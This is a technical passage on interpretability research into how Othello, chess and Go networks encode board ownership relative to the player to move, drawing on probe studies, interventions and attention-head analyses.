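### The colour-swap symmetry

The claim that legality depends only on ownership follows from the flanking rule. Let s be a square and δ one of the eight directions, so that s + δ is the neighbour of s in that direction. With b for colour and σ for the player to move, as before, a move on s is legal exactly when s is empty and, for at least one direction δ and some k of at least 1,

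b(s + jδ) = −σ for j = 1, …, k

b(s + (k + 1)δ) = σ

The first line describes an unbroken run of k opposing discs, and the second the mover's own disc at the far end. Now multiply both lines by σ. Since σ² = 1 and r = σ b, they become

r(s + jδ) = −1 for j = 1, …, k

r(s + (k + 1)δ) = 1

The condition that s is empty becomes r(s) = 0. The rule no longer contains colour or turn as separate terms, so the relative board alone determines the legal squares. Swapping all colours and the player to move flips the signs of both b and σ, so their product r and the legal squares stay the same.

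After Black opens with D3, for example, White may play C3, C5 or E3. Suppose someone turns over all five discs and lets Black move instead. White then holds D3, D4, D5 and E4, Black holds only E5, and Black's legal moves are again C3, C5 and E3.

Two positions with the same relative board are either identical or differ only by swapping the colours, so the relative board leaves out only which player is Black.

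The symmetry extends from the list of legal moves to their probabilities. Li and colleagues describe their synthetic games as a uniform sample of the leaves of the game tree, which would make a move more likely if more games can follow it. Nanda describes a uniform choice among legal moves. Cao and colleagues tested a public collection of random games and found no significant departure from uniform choice after any common five-move opening. The symmetry holds under either description. The rule for flipping discs treats both colours alike, so swapping the colours turns every possible continuation into another one on the same squares and leaves the number of continuations unchanged.

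A network trained on skilful play wouldn't need colour either. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), a study of perfect play on a 6 × 6 board, scores a finished game from the perspective of the side to move. The score is Black's winning margin if that side is Black, and the negative of that margin if it is White. This is the same multiplication by σ, applied to the game's result.

### One set of detectors instead of two

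To predict legal moves, the network has to detect flanking patterns. For example, C1 is legal if it is empty, the disc on D2 is "theirs" and the disc on E3 is "mine". With a relative code, one neuron can detect this pattern on both players' turns, and neuron 1393 seems to do roughly this. With an absolute code, this pattern becomes two cases. Either D2 is white, E3 is black and Black moves next, or D2 is black, E3 is white and White moves next.

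A single neuron can't cover both cases, even if it also receives the turn, for much the same reason that a linear probe can't read colour. The two cases give σ, b(D2) and b(E3) opposite values, so a weighted sum of them plus a constant can be positive in both cases only if the constant is positive. The neuron is then also active in at least one case of every other opposite pair, even though this line of discs doesn't make C1 legal in those cases.

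The network would therefore need two neurons for this pattern, or it would first have to multiply each disc's colour by the turn. That multiplication takes only a few hidden units per square, but it produces a relative code. A network that stored colour and converted it this way would have both codes, and the probes find only one.

Each pattern consists of an empty square, a direction and a number of opposing discs. There are 960 patterns, excluding the four centre squares, which are never empty. Othello-GPT would need up to 960 detectors with a relative code and up to 1,920 with an absolute one.

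This is a real saving, but the network could have managed without it. It has 16,384 MLP neurons across eight layers, and Nanda suspects that it is larger than the task requires. Li and colleagues also trained it with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundant copies. The relative code doesn't save storage, since both codes need two directions for most squares. Gradient descent lowers the prediction error without direct pressure to use few neurons, so it won't necessarily find the code that uses the fewest.

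The relative code may be faster to learn. A relative detector is useful on both players' turns, so training can improve it on about twice as many positions as a detector for one colour. This advantage comes from small patterns, such as the one on C1, D2 and E3, which occur on both players' turns. Whole boards do not provide it in games without passes, because the number of discs then determines whose turn it is. Swapping the colours changes the player to move but not the number of discs, so a position and its colour swap cannot both occur in such games.

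The same flanking pattern can occur in many places on the board, but Othello-GPT uses separate neurons for separate squares, as a commenter notes on the LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024). The commenter doubts that sharing detectors across squares would be more efficient, because each prediction would require applying the shared detector once for every place the pattern might occur. Sharing detectors between colours doesn't have this problem, because only one player moves next and the network needs each detector just once per prediction.

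A game in which Black and White follow different rules would test the economy argument more directly. If Black could flank only along diagonals, for instance, and White only along rows and columns, the two players would share no flanking patterns, so a relative code would save no detectors for legal moves. If a network trained on this game still stored ownership, there would have to be another cause, perhaps how attention collects the moves. The altered games of Chawla and colleagues don't provide this test, because their rules treat both players alike.

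### Attention heads that follow one player

A relative code requires the network to sort earlier moves by player. In a game without passes, a move's position in the list is enough to identify who played it, and the network receives that position as part of its input. Nanda proposed an experiment for others to try, which subtracts the average input vector for odd positions from the average for even ones to get a direction for "I am playing white". He did not run it himself.

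The network need not work out who is Black in order to tell the two players' moves apart. Count positions from zero, and let π be 1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. An attention head at position t decides how much to attend to an earlier position i by multiplying a linear function of one vector by a linear function of the other. It can therefore compute the score

score(t, i) = c π(t) π(i)

Positions with the same parity as t contain the moves of the player who has just moved, who is the opponent of the player about to move. The head attends to the opponent's moves if c is positive and to the moves of the player about to move if c is negative. The product of π(t) and π(i) is an XOR, which a linear probe can't compute but an attention head can in a single step.

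Some attention heads follow only the current player's moves or only the opponent's. In two examples that Nanda and colleagues show, the attention switches between even and odd positions after every move. Nanda had seen such heads when he first looked at the network, before he found the relative code, but only later recognised them as a clue.

Hazineh and colleagues classified all the heads in their own eight-layer network. The table gives the percentage of each kind, combining their categories for heads that attend to the first move or to the most recent moves.

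| Layer | Mine | Theirs | First or latest moves | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 28.8 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 49.2 | 24.2 |

In Hazineh and colleagues' figures, every head in the third and fourth layers is a "mine" or "theirs" head, but between a quarter and three eighths of the heads in the first two layers fall under "other". Their text nevertheless says that all four layers contain only "mine" and "theirs" heads. Each layer has eight heads, so the first has about three "mine" heads and two "theirs" heads. In the original network, Nanda and colleagues found two and three respectively, also five of eight. Hazineh and colleagues found such heads even in a network with a single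 layer.

The shares fall sharply in the last two layers, by which point the network has nearly finished computing who owns each disc. In the early layers, the heads attend to a player's moves across the whole game, but in later layers they attend mainly to the most recent ones.

These heads show that the relative code takes little computation, but an absolute code would have taken no more. A head that follows Black's moves on every turn needs only the score c π(i), which doesn't depend on π(t). If the network stored colour, such heads would be the natural way to find out who placed each disc. But nearly every head in the third and fourth layers switches with the turn, so few could play this role. This supports the relative code more strongly than the small amount of computation does, because the network uses the relative method even though a simpler absolute one was available.

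Comparing positions in the move list is not enough for the four discs that start on the board. No move placed them, so the parity of a move can't show whether the white disc on E5 is "mine". For these squares, the network must determine which player moves next.

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, found that the network also represents whose turn it is. He trained a network of the same design on 5 million random games, after which it predicted legal moves in 99.8% of positions. Linear probes identified the colour of the next player with more than 99% accuracy, and the directions for "Black to play" and "White to play" were almost exact opposites.

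Baldwin then changed the network's representation of whose turn it was, for example by adding the "Black to play" direction to the activations when White was about to move. In one case, he did this after the first layer. The board that his probes read did not change at once, but it shifted over the middle layers to match the new turn, with some mistakes. The network then predicted nearly the right set of moves for the other player, plus two illegal ones. The method worked consistently over many games, except in the first several moves. It caused the fewest errors when he applied it in the first layer, and later layers required a larger change.

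Baldwin's result suggests that the turn helps to determine ownership from the start. If the network stored colours and used the turn only at the end, reversing the turn early on should not have changed how the middle layers compute the board. Attention heads that compare positions would explain the result, because reversing the turn would make the "mine" heads attend to the opponent's moves.

### Changing every label after every move

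A relative code seems to have an obvious drawback, because every disc that a move doesn't flip changes its label. In the 1,000 single-flip moves that Cao and colleagues examined, which fall between the 11th and the 35th move of a game, an average of 25 other discs went from "mine" to "theirs" or the reverse. A program that kept a relative board and updated it square by square would have to change 26 entries after such a move, counting the new disc. With an absolute board it would have to change two. (A better program could keep one list of squares for each player and swap the names of the lists.)

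Othello-GPT has to work out the board after every move in parallel, using the moves up to that point. Deriving each board from the one before it would require about as many layers as there are moves, as Nanda and colleagues point out, and a game has up to 60 moves while the network has eight layers. When the turn changes, the "mine" and "theirs" heads exchange the moves they attend to, and the same weights produce the new labels without any component having to look up the previous ones and reverse them.

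A player-relative code may still require some sign changes. In the later layers, heads can also copy partial results from earlier positions, where some labels are already in place. These labels match the current ones if the same player was about to move at both positions, and have the opposite sign otherwise. A "theirs" head attends only to positions where the labels match, because the opponent moved last both there and at the current position, while a "mine" head attends only to positions where the signs are opposite. Each head could therefore use one fixed sign, positive for "theirs" heads and negative for "mine" heads, and its weights could include that sign without extra computation. Whether the heads work this way is an open question, but researchers could test it by checking how each head's weights transform the ownership directions.

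### Passes

In the formal model of *Semi-Strongly solved*, a forced pass counts as the player's only legal move, and Chawla and colleagues also count it as a move when they define their games. If Othello-GPT's move lists recorded passes in this way, turn parity would always be reliable. But they leave passes out. (Nanda and Cao and colleagues both describe a vocabulary of 61 tokens that includes one for passing, but none of the roughly 990,000 games that Cao and colleagues used contains it.)

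With t moves and p passes so far, the player to move is given by

σ = (−1)^(t + p)

After one pass, parity therefore indicates the wrong player. The pass also reverses the correct "mine" or "theirs" label of every disc, although no disc changes colour.

The network needs the board to detect a pass, because a player passes only when they have no legal move. But it also needs to know whose turn it is to compute a relative board. It could first compute the board for the player whom parity indicates and check for legal moves. If there are none, the other player must be next. The network could then keep the labels and search for the reversed pattern, in which "mine" discs lie between the empty square and a "theirs" disc, but this would require the second set of detectors that a relative code is supposed to make unnecessary. Alternatively, it could correct the turn and reverse the labels. At later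 positions, the move list also provides evidence of the pass, because it contains a move that would be illegal for the player whom parity indicates.

Othello-GPT appears to handle passes. Li and colleagues found that its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. If one prediction in a hundred came after a pass, at most 1% of those predictions could be illegal, even if all the errors occurred there. The low error rate doesn't prove that the network always identifies the right player, because some moves chosen for the wrong player would be legal by chance. Baldwin notes that passes occur mainly near the end of a game, and according to Nanda and colleagues, an empty square is increasingly likely to be legal by then.

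The probe studies handle passes differently. Nanda removed games that contained a pass. Nanda and colleagues and Lee and colleagues use a parity rule that mislabels every disc after a single pass if the data include such games. Baldwin avoids this by converting each board to the perspective of the player who actually moves next, as do Cao and colleagues. Cao and colleagues still leave out positions with a pass from several experiments, such as their study of single flips, where a pass would have reversed the expected result.

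None of these studies reports separate results for positions after a pass, so it remains untested which player's discs the network encodes as "mine" there, and overall accuracy can't answer the question. After the seventh layer, Nanda and colleagues' probe is 99.6% accurate with labels based on parity, and Cao and colleagues' probe is 99.5% accurate with labels from replayed games. The two methods give every disc opposite labels after a single pass, yet the scores are nearly equal, so such positions probably have little weight in at least one of the averages. For the same reason, Baldwin's probe for the next player could exceed 99% even if it detected only parity.

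The choice of labels may also explain part of the drop in accuracy that Nanda and colleagues found near the end of a game. If their games included passes and the network follows the player who actually moves next, some of the apparent errors would come from wrong labels.

Researchers could test directly, with few new methods, whether the network follows the player whose turn it really is or only the parity of the move number. They could train a relative probe on games without passes and apply it to positions after exactly one pass. If the network follows the real player, the probe's answers should match the labels from a replay of the game. If it follows parity, they should be reversed on nearly every disc. Early layers might follow parity and later ones the real player, because the network can't recognise a pass until it has computed much of the board. Researchers could also check whether,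 after a pass, the "mine" and "theirs" heads still attend to every other move or follow the player who moved twice.

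## Chess, Go and Othello with altered rules

If Othello-GPT stores ownership because the same rules apply to both players, networks trained on other turn-based games should store it too. Researchers have probed networks trained on chess and on altered versions of Othello, and Nanda noticed a parallel in Go. The results from altered Othello support the explanation best. The evidence from chess is mixed, because the most accurate chess probes could not have distinguished ownership from colour, and in some chess networks a linear probe can read colour directly.

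### Separate probes for White and Black in chess

For *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen trained transformers on the text of chess games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with each character as a token. His later paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), covers two networks with 8 and 16 layers, each with a residual stream of 512 numbers. He trained them on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Neither network was given the board or the rules, but 99.6% and 99.8% of their moves are legal.

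Each of Karvonen's linear probes gives a square one of 13 labels: empty, or one of six piece types for either player. He used Nanda and colleagues' relative labels but trained one group of 64 probes on White's turns and another on Black's. On 10,000 new games, the best probes were 99.6% accurate for the larger network and 99.1% for the smaller one, compared with about 75% for networks with random weights.

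These figures cannot show whether the encoding is relative, because "mine" always means the same colour within each group, as it does in Nanda's separate probes for Othello-GPT. Each group of probes would score equally well whether the network stored ownership or colour.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) states that linear probes on chess networks succeeded only with relative labels, citing Karvonen's earlier work. The paper's own probes can't test this, because they read the network only at the full stop after each move number, where White always moves next. The claim seems to rest on one result in Karvonen's first report. He trained a single linear probe with absolute labels on both players' turns, and it labelled 86% of squares correctly. Probes in the same report that covered only one player's turns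 scored between 98.0% and 99.2%.

An accuracy of 86% means about nine wrong squares per board. If the network stored colour along the same directions on every turn, one probe should have worked about as well as two. If it used unrelated directions on the two players' turns, a single probe could still have added them together, although 768 combinations of piece and square might interfere with one another in 512 dimensions. The low score is easiest to explain if the directions reverse between turns, as they do in Othello-GPT. It is higher than the 75% of the absolute Othello probes, but colour is also easier to guess in chess. On a board with n pieces, a probe that recognises every empty square and every type of piece but guesses colours by coin toss has an accuracy of

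1 − n/128

or 81% with 24 pieces. It can do better still by guessing that pieces on the first two ranks are white.

However, Karvonen doesn't say which characters this probe covered, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the activations at some characters contain little information about the board. Some of the errors may therefore be unrelated to the labels. A comparison is still needed with a single probe that uses relative labels and is trained on the same activations from both players' turns.

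### Features that follow the player to move

Karvonen and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the chess network's activations after the sixth layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large set. It trains without labels, so the features it finds don't depend on a choice of labels. The features the researchers could interpret usually took the point of view of the player to move. A typical one was "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned".

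One feature was active for a white knight on E2 when Black moved next and for a black knight on E7 when White moved next. Karvonen and colleagues tentatively suggest that it represents an opposing knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank. If so, the feature is defined relative to the player to move in both piece colour and board orientation.

Othello never requires mirroring, but chess does, because its rules are not fully symmetric between the players. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, pawns only move forward. If u is a step of one rank up the board, and σ is now 1 when White moves next and −1 when Black does, a pawn on square s advances to

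s + σu

The turn σ cancels in Othello's flanking rule but not in the rules for chess pawns, because White's and Black's pawns move in opposite directions. The relative board alone therefore doesn't determine the legal moves in chess, but it does if the board is also mirrored by reversing the order of the ranks on Black's turns. The ordinary moves of the other pieces need only relative labels, without mirroring, so a network could share most of its detectors between the players but not those for pawns. If it did mirror the board, it would have to convert its predictions back, because the text of a game names the actual squares.

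Karvonen's separate groups of probes would hide any mirroring of the board, because each group learns its own directions. Applying the probes for White's turns to Black's turns would reveal it. If the network stores colour, the probes should still give the right colours. If it stores "mine versus theirs" without mirroring the board, they should swap the colours. If it also mirrors the board, they should both swap the colours and place the pieces on the reflected squares.

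Karvonen tested whether the network uses the directions he found with probes. In 5,000 positions he picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the matching direction, for example "my pawn on C2", from the residual stream. He then sampled five moves. In the larger network, 92.0% of them were legal on a board without that piece, compared with 40.5% when he left the activations alone. In the smaller network the figures were 90.4% and 41.0%. The directions therefore affect the moves, but the result fits both a "mine versus theirs" coding and a coding by colour, because "my pawn" is always white on White's turns and black on Black's.

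### Chess probes with absolute labels

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used linear probes with absolute labels on 24 chess networks, and many of these probes worked well. Each network has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Moves are written as pairs of squares, such as e2e4, and the probes read the final layer after every completed move by either player.

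Balogh and Jelasity give little reason for their choice of labels beyond following Li and colleagues. They acknowledge that absolute labels are harder for linear probes to learn, but note that their accuracies match or exceed Karvonen's. That is true mainly of the 12 networks they trained together with a probe, where accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 100%. Those networks provide little evidence about which encoding develops by itself, because the training directly favoured making colour linearly readable.

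For the other 12 networks, Balogh and Jelasity trained the probes afterwards, without changing the networks. Accuracy ranged from 82.4% to 97.3%, so even the highest was slightly below Karvonen's figures. The table shows the six of these networks that learned only to predict the next token. Its last column counts only squares that hold a piece or where the probe predicts one.

| Training games | Accuracy on all squares (%) | Accuracy on squares with pieces (%) |
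|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2 | 60.1 |
| 2 million random | 91.8 | 78.6 |
| 10 million random | 95.5 | 88.1 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 90.1 | 74.7 |
| 8 million with the chess program Stockfish | 96.4 | 88.6 |
| 16 million from Lichess | 97.0 | 91.8 |

A label counts as correct only if both the type and the colour of the piece are right, so in the network trained on Lichess games, the probe gets the colour right for at least 91.8% of pieces. Guessing colours from where pieces stand could explain part of this. That should help much less in random games, where pieces end up all over the board, yet the probe still reaches 88.1% there. Colour is therefore more linearly readable in these networks than in Othello-GPT.

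This seems to conflict with the 86% that Karvonen found, also using Lichess games. The two studies differ in network size, layer and notation. Balogh and Jelasity always read the network at the end of a move, while Karvonen's text has a full stop before White's moves and a space before Black's. Balogh and Jelasity's notation also gives the starting square of every move, so a piece is easier to follow across the board.

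High accuracy with absolute labels doesn't rule out a relative code, since a network can store both. A linear probe can also recover colour if the network encodes ownership along somewhat different directions on the two players' turns, which might happen because white and black pawns move differently. Balogh and Jelasity did not train relative probes for comparison.

### Whether the decoded chess boards matter

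Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the boards their probes decode have no causal role in the predictions of most of their networks. In their main experiment, an adversary plays White and tries to provoke an invalid prediction from the network, which plays Black. One version always chooses the legal move that makes the probe's board most inaccurate, which should be an effective attack if the network relies on that board. Against the next-token network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54.1% of 1,000 games, while an adversary moving at random succeeded in 67.3%. Another adversary, which maximised the probability of an illegal reply, succeeded in 97.2%.

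When the attack on the board made this network predict an illegal move, the move would have been legal on the decoded board in only 14% of cases, so the decoded board was usually closer to the truth than the prediction was. This uses the definition of the figure in the results caption. The text describes the reverse, but only the caption's definition supports that conclusion.

Balogh and Jelasity then compared two gradients at the final layer, one for changing the activations to improve the prediction and the other for changing them to improve the probe's reconstruction of the board. The two gradients were almost at right angles in all 24 networks.

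These results are weaker evidence about the middle layers. After the final layer, the network only converts its final vector into token scores, so no later computation can use a board stored there. Karvonen found a similar pattern when he intervened on one layer of the smaller chess network at a time. The share of legal moves reached 85.5% at the fifth layer but only 42.5% at the eighth, hardly more than without any intervention. The board could guide the choice of move in the middle of the network and merely remain in the final vector afterward.

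The networks may instead choose moves based on whether each piece belongs to the current player or the opponent, and encode colour only as a by-product. Intervening in the middle layers along both the ownership and colour directions could distinguish between these explanations.

### Pieces that never change colour

Chess may also differ from Othello because its pieces keep their colour. If a piece has moved, it belongs to whoever made the last move to its square. An attention head that finds this move can copy the player's colour, which stays correct until the piece moves away or is captured. In Othello, copying is not enough because the player who placed a disc may no longer own it.

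Permanent colours and the asymmetry of pawns make an absolute code easier to compute in chess. A chess network is therefore more likely to store colour as well as ownership, and finding that it does would be less informative. A relative code still has an advantage because some rules are the same for both players. For example, neither player may move a rook onto a square occupied by their own piece. Karvonen explains his results similarly, guessing that the network learns one "program" for choosing a move and reuses it for both players.

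### Othello with altered rules

Chawla and colleagues trained networks of the same size as Othello-GPT on ordinary Othello and three altered games. NoMidFlip keeps Othello's starting position and legal moves, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in a flanked line. DelFlank starts from a more open position, allows a move on any square next to one of the player's own discs, and deletes flanked discs instead of flipping them. Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled, so that a token no longer refers to its usual square.

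Linear probes with relative labels accurately recovered the board in all of these games. Unlike Karvonen's probes, they cover both players' turns together. Such a probe would fail on a network that stored only colour and turn, for the same reason that absolute probes fail on Othello-GPT. Chawla and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that the relative code recurs, and they show that it doesn't depend on flips or on the flanking rule for legal moves.

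Chawla and colleagues report no probes with absolute labels, so it is unknown whether any of these networks also stores colour. DelFlank would be the most interesting game to test. Its discs keep their colour until they disappear, as chess pieces do, but it has no pawns and its rules treat the two players exactly alike. If an absolute probe succeeded there, permanent colours would probably be the reason. The networks and training data are public, so the experiment would need only new probes.

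The researchers also trained networks on equal mixtures of two games and compared the directions that probes found for each game. They measured cosine similarity before and after applying the single rotation that best aligned the two sets of directions. Some improvement is inevitable, because a rotation in 512 dimensions can bring even random sets of this size to a similarity of about 0.68.

| Compared with ordinary Othello | Similarity before rotation | Similarity after rotation |
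|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | up to 0.05 higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |

The high similarity for NoMidFlip is not very surprising, since the same moves often lead to the same board in both games. A square's directions differ more between the games when its contents are more likely to differ, and by the eighth layer this probability explains 95% of the variation in how dissimilar the directions are. The directions for "empty" are almost identical, because a filled square stays filled in both games.

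The figures for Iago show that scrambling the names of the squares changes where the network stores the board but hardly affects its internal arrangement. Chawla and colleagues confirmed this by estimating a single rotation from activations across all layers. They gave the network an ordinary Othello game, applied that rotation to its activations at one of the first seven layers, and obtained nearly perfect predictions for the matching game in scrambled notation.

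Interventions provide a stronger test of whether the games share a code. Chawla and colleagues changed a disc from "mine" to "theirs", or the reverse, or erased it, by adding the probe's direction for the new label at every layer:

x′ = x + γw

Here w is that direction and γ sets the size of the change. They then counted errors on the altered board the way Li and colleagues did. Directions from one game's probe worked nearly as well in the other game as that game's own directions. This held even for ordinary Othello and DelFlank, whose directions are only moderately similar before rotation.

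The interventions are also evidence about whether the network uses ownership or colour. If it used colour, adding the direction for "mine" would have the right effect on one player's turns and the wrong effect on the other's. A low error over both players' turns is therefore hard to explain unless the network uses ownership.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They fitted a linear map between the final activations of each pair of models and measured how closely the mapped activations matched. This method doesn't use labels for the discs, so a close match doesn't show whether the models encode them as "mine" and "theirs" or as black and white.

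### Go and networks that receive a relative board

After finding the "mine versus theirs" encoding, Nanda wrote that he had since seen the same observation in Haoxing Du's analysis of Go networks, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*. The analysis examines Leela Zero, an open-source copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, and describes the network as having a concept of its own stones and the opponent's, but not of black or white stones.

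Leela Zero did not have to learn the "mine versus theirs" frame, because its input already uses it. The input consists of 18 grids the size of the board. Eight mark the current player's stones over the last eight time steps, eight mark the opponent's, and two indicate which colour moves next. AlphaGo Zero's input is the same except that it uses a single grid for the turn, which makes 17 in all. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) likewise describes eight of these as the current player's stones. Leela Zero's estimate of the result is also relative, with +1 meaning a predicted win for the current player. The parallel shows that engineers also found this frame suitable for a network that plays both sides, but it is not a second case of a network that learned the frame from a list of moves.

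In Go, White usually receives extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second, so two positions with the same relative board can have different winners. A commenter on the analysis of Leela Zero asked how the network could account for komi without knowing who was Black. Another replied that the two grids that encode whose turn it is also indicate whether the current player receives or gives away the 7.5 points.

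AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, applies the same principle to chess. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the network always receives the board from the perspective of the side to play. When that side is Black, the program flips the board vertically and horizontally. The vertical flip makes both players' pawns advance in the same direction. The horizontal flip moves Black's king from the E file to the D file, so the two players' starting positions don't match exactly. A separate input indicates which side is playing, and the network can use this to account for the difference.

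## Flipped discs and legal squares

Besides the contents of each square, flipped discs and legal squares are linearly readable from Othello-GPT's activations. A flipped disc is one whose colour the latest move changed, and a legal square is an empty one on which the player to move may place a disc. The current relative board determines which squares are legal but not which discs have just flipped, even when combined with the latest move. Suppose a player has just moved to A1 and now owns A1, B1, C1 and D1. The move may have flipped B1 alone, with C1 at the far end of the line, or both B1 and C1, with D1 at the far end, or nothing in this row. A probe for flipped discs therefore tests for information that the current board doesn't contain.

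### How relative labels change after a move

Let r(s) be the relative label of a square before a move and r′(s) its label afterwards, with 1 for mine, −1 for theirs and 0 for empty as before. Let f(s) be 1 if the move flips the disc on s, and n(s) be 1 if the move places its new disc there. Both are 0 otherwise. If the opponent moves next, then

r′(s) = −r(s) − 2f(s) − n(s)

An unflipped disc switches between "mine" and "theirs" because only the first term applies. A flipped disc was "theirs" for the player who moved, so its new label is 1 − 2 = −1, still "theirs". The square where the new disc is placed goes from 0 to −1, also "theirs". After Black opens with D3, the flipped disc on D4 stays at −1, while D5 and E4 go from 1 to −1 and E5 goes from −1 to 1.

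If the opponent has to pass, the same player moves again, so every sign on the right-hand side reverses. Unflipped discs keep their labels, and the flipped and new discs are labelled "mine".

D4 is labelled "theirs" both before and after Black plays D3, but a network that works out the board from White's point of view still has to update it. The term −r(s) is the old board as White, the next player, sees it, and on that board D4 is "mine". Black's move flips the disc, and the term −2f(s) changes D4 from "mine" to "theirs".

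If neither player passes, every disc that the latest move placed or flipped is "theirs", so the network can label those discs with little computation. *othello gpt 0* (2025), a replication with a smaller network on a 6 × 6 board, found that a probe recognised "theirs" about 5 percentage points more accurately than "mine", a difference of 1.8 squares. The post suggests that this rule explains the difference.

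The remaining labels depend heavily on flips. Garg's baseline features record who placed each disc but ignore flips. Adding the network's activations to these features raised the accuracy of a linear probe with relative labels from 80.8% to 98.9%, but made no difference with absolute labels.

### A linear direction for flipped discs

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. They trained a linear probe to separate flipped squares from all others, with the same set-up as for the board. They measured its performance by F1 score rather than accuracy, because if a move flips two discs, a probe that labels every square "not flipped" is still right on 62 of 64 squares. The F1 score combines the share of squares labelled "flipped" that were actually flipped with the share of flipped squares that the probe labelled correctly.

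The score is 74.8 in the first column of their results, 91.6 in the third and 97.1 in the sixth, and it then slips to 96.3 in the eighth. The first column most likely stands for the activations after the first layer, as it does for the relative board probe, because the embedding of a single move carries too little information about the board to reach such a score. If c is the number of flipped discs that the probe finds and e the number it misses or wrongly reports, then

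F1 = 2c / (2c + e)

A score of 74.8 thus means about 67 errors for every 100 flipped discs found, and a score of 97.1 means about 6.

Nanda and colleagues then checked whether this direction affects the network's predictions. In each test position, they picked one disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the activations. If the network uses the direction, it should now predict moves as if the disc had not flipped. By the update rule, removing f(s) raises the label from −1 to 1, so the disc should count as "mine". Errors averaged 0.486 per position, compared with 1.686 without the edit. The edit removed about 71% of the errors, less than the roughly 96% removed by editing ownership directly.

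This is good evidence that the direction matters, but weaker evidence that flips have a separate direction. Flipped discs are always "theirs" unless a player has passed, so a probe trained to find them may learn a direction that partly overlaps with "theirs". Subtracting it would then also remove some of the ownership signal, and the predictions would change even if the network never used information about flips. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, dealt with this overlap by making the flipped direction orthogonal to the one for "yours". Repeating Nanda and colleagues' intervention with such a direction would separate the two effects.

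### Why a network that cannot update a board encodes flips

Othello-GPT has too few layers to update its board after every move. By the layer where it has finished computing the previous board, it has also finished the current one. A program that did update its board move by move would have an obvious reason to store which discs flipped. Because Othello-GPT doesn't work this way, Nanda and colleagues call its flipped feature unexpected and treat it as a hint about how the network computes the rest of the board.

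A disc belongs to whoever last placed or flipped it, so the model could use flips in parallel to work out who owns each square. The activations at each position would record which discs that position's move took, and later positions would collect these records through attention. The most recent record for each square would determine its owner. Nanda saw signs of this in one game. When he split the ownership signal into each layer's contributions, the MLPs added almost nothing for most squares but had a strong effect on a stripe of discs that the opponent had just taken. He suggested that MLPs may compute the captures and attention may combine them.

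Flips are hard to compute because each move's flips depend on the board before it, which depends on earlier flips. The network can get around this by starting with a guess. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a neuron that Lin and colleagues found in the second layer. It activates when a player has just moved to a particular edge square and the next two squares in line are filled. It then pushes those two squares and the one beyond them towards "theirs". This rule is often right, but it doesn't check who owns the filled squares, so it can register flips that never happened. Later layers can correct the error with a better estimate of the board, which fits the steady rise of both the flip and the board scores over the first six layers.

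Maar describes a more exact condition, which holds when a given number of "mine" discs lie in one direction before a "yours" disc. The "mine" discs are the ones that flip, labelled from the perspective of the player about to lose them, as in the update rule.

A less interesting explanation is that the probe combines two boards. Rearranging the rule gives

f(s) = −½ [r′(s) + r(s) + n(s)]

If attention copies an estimate of the previous board into the current position, a linear probe can add the two boards and find the flips, even if no component of the network computes flips as a separate property. The early neuron and the MLP contributions show components acting on captures, which is evidence that copying isn't the full explanation. But both write to the ownership directions, so they don't show that the network also stores a separate record of flips for later positions to read.

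Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer a way to find out. They distinguish three ways training can shape the activations at a position. In direct learning, the network needs a feature for the very next prediction. In pre-caching, later positions use the feature through attention. In circuit sharing, the network learns the feature at other positions and computes it here too because the weights are the same everywhere. The latest flips don't help to choose the next move once the current board is known, but they can still help directly as a step towards computing that board, or through pre-caching as a record for later positions.

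Rofin and colleagues can switch off pre-caching by blocking the training signal from later predictions to earlier positions. They have not reported probes for flipped discs in a network trained this way. If the flipped-disc probe's F1 score fell much more than the board probe's accuracy, the better explanation would be that the network records flips for use at later positions.

### Legal squares in the output layer

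For legality, linearity in the last layer is no discovery. The network scores a move on square s by

z(s) = u(s) · x

where x is the final vector after normalisation and u(s) is the part of the output matrix that belongs to s. Training on random legal moves pushes all legal squares to about the same score and all illegal ones far below it. In the games that Nanda examined, the natural logarithm of the predicted probability was around −2 for legal moves and −11 for illegal ones, a ratio of roughly 8,000 to 1. Any network with this output layer that predicts legal moves well must make legality linearly readable at the end.

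A linear readout of legal squares isn't guaranteed to work in earlier layers. Legality isn't a linear function of the board, because a move is legal only if several squares along at least one line all have the right labels. The network has to compute this with nonlinear steps, and the layer where a linear readout begins to work shows how far that computation has progressed.

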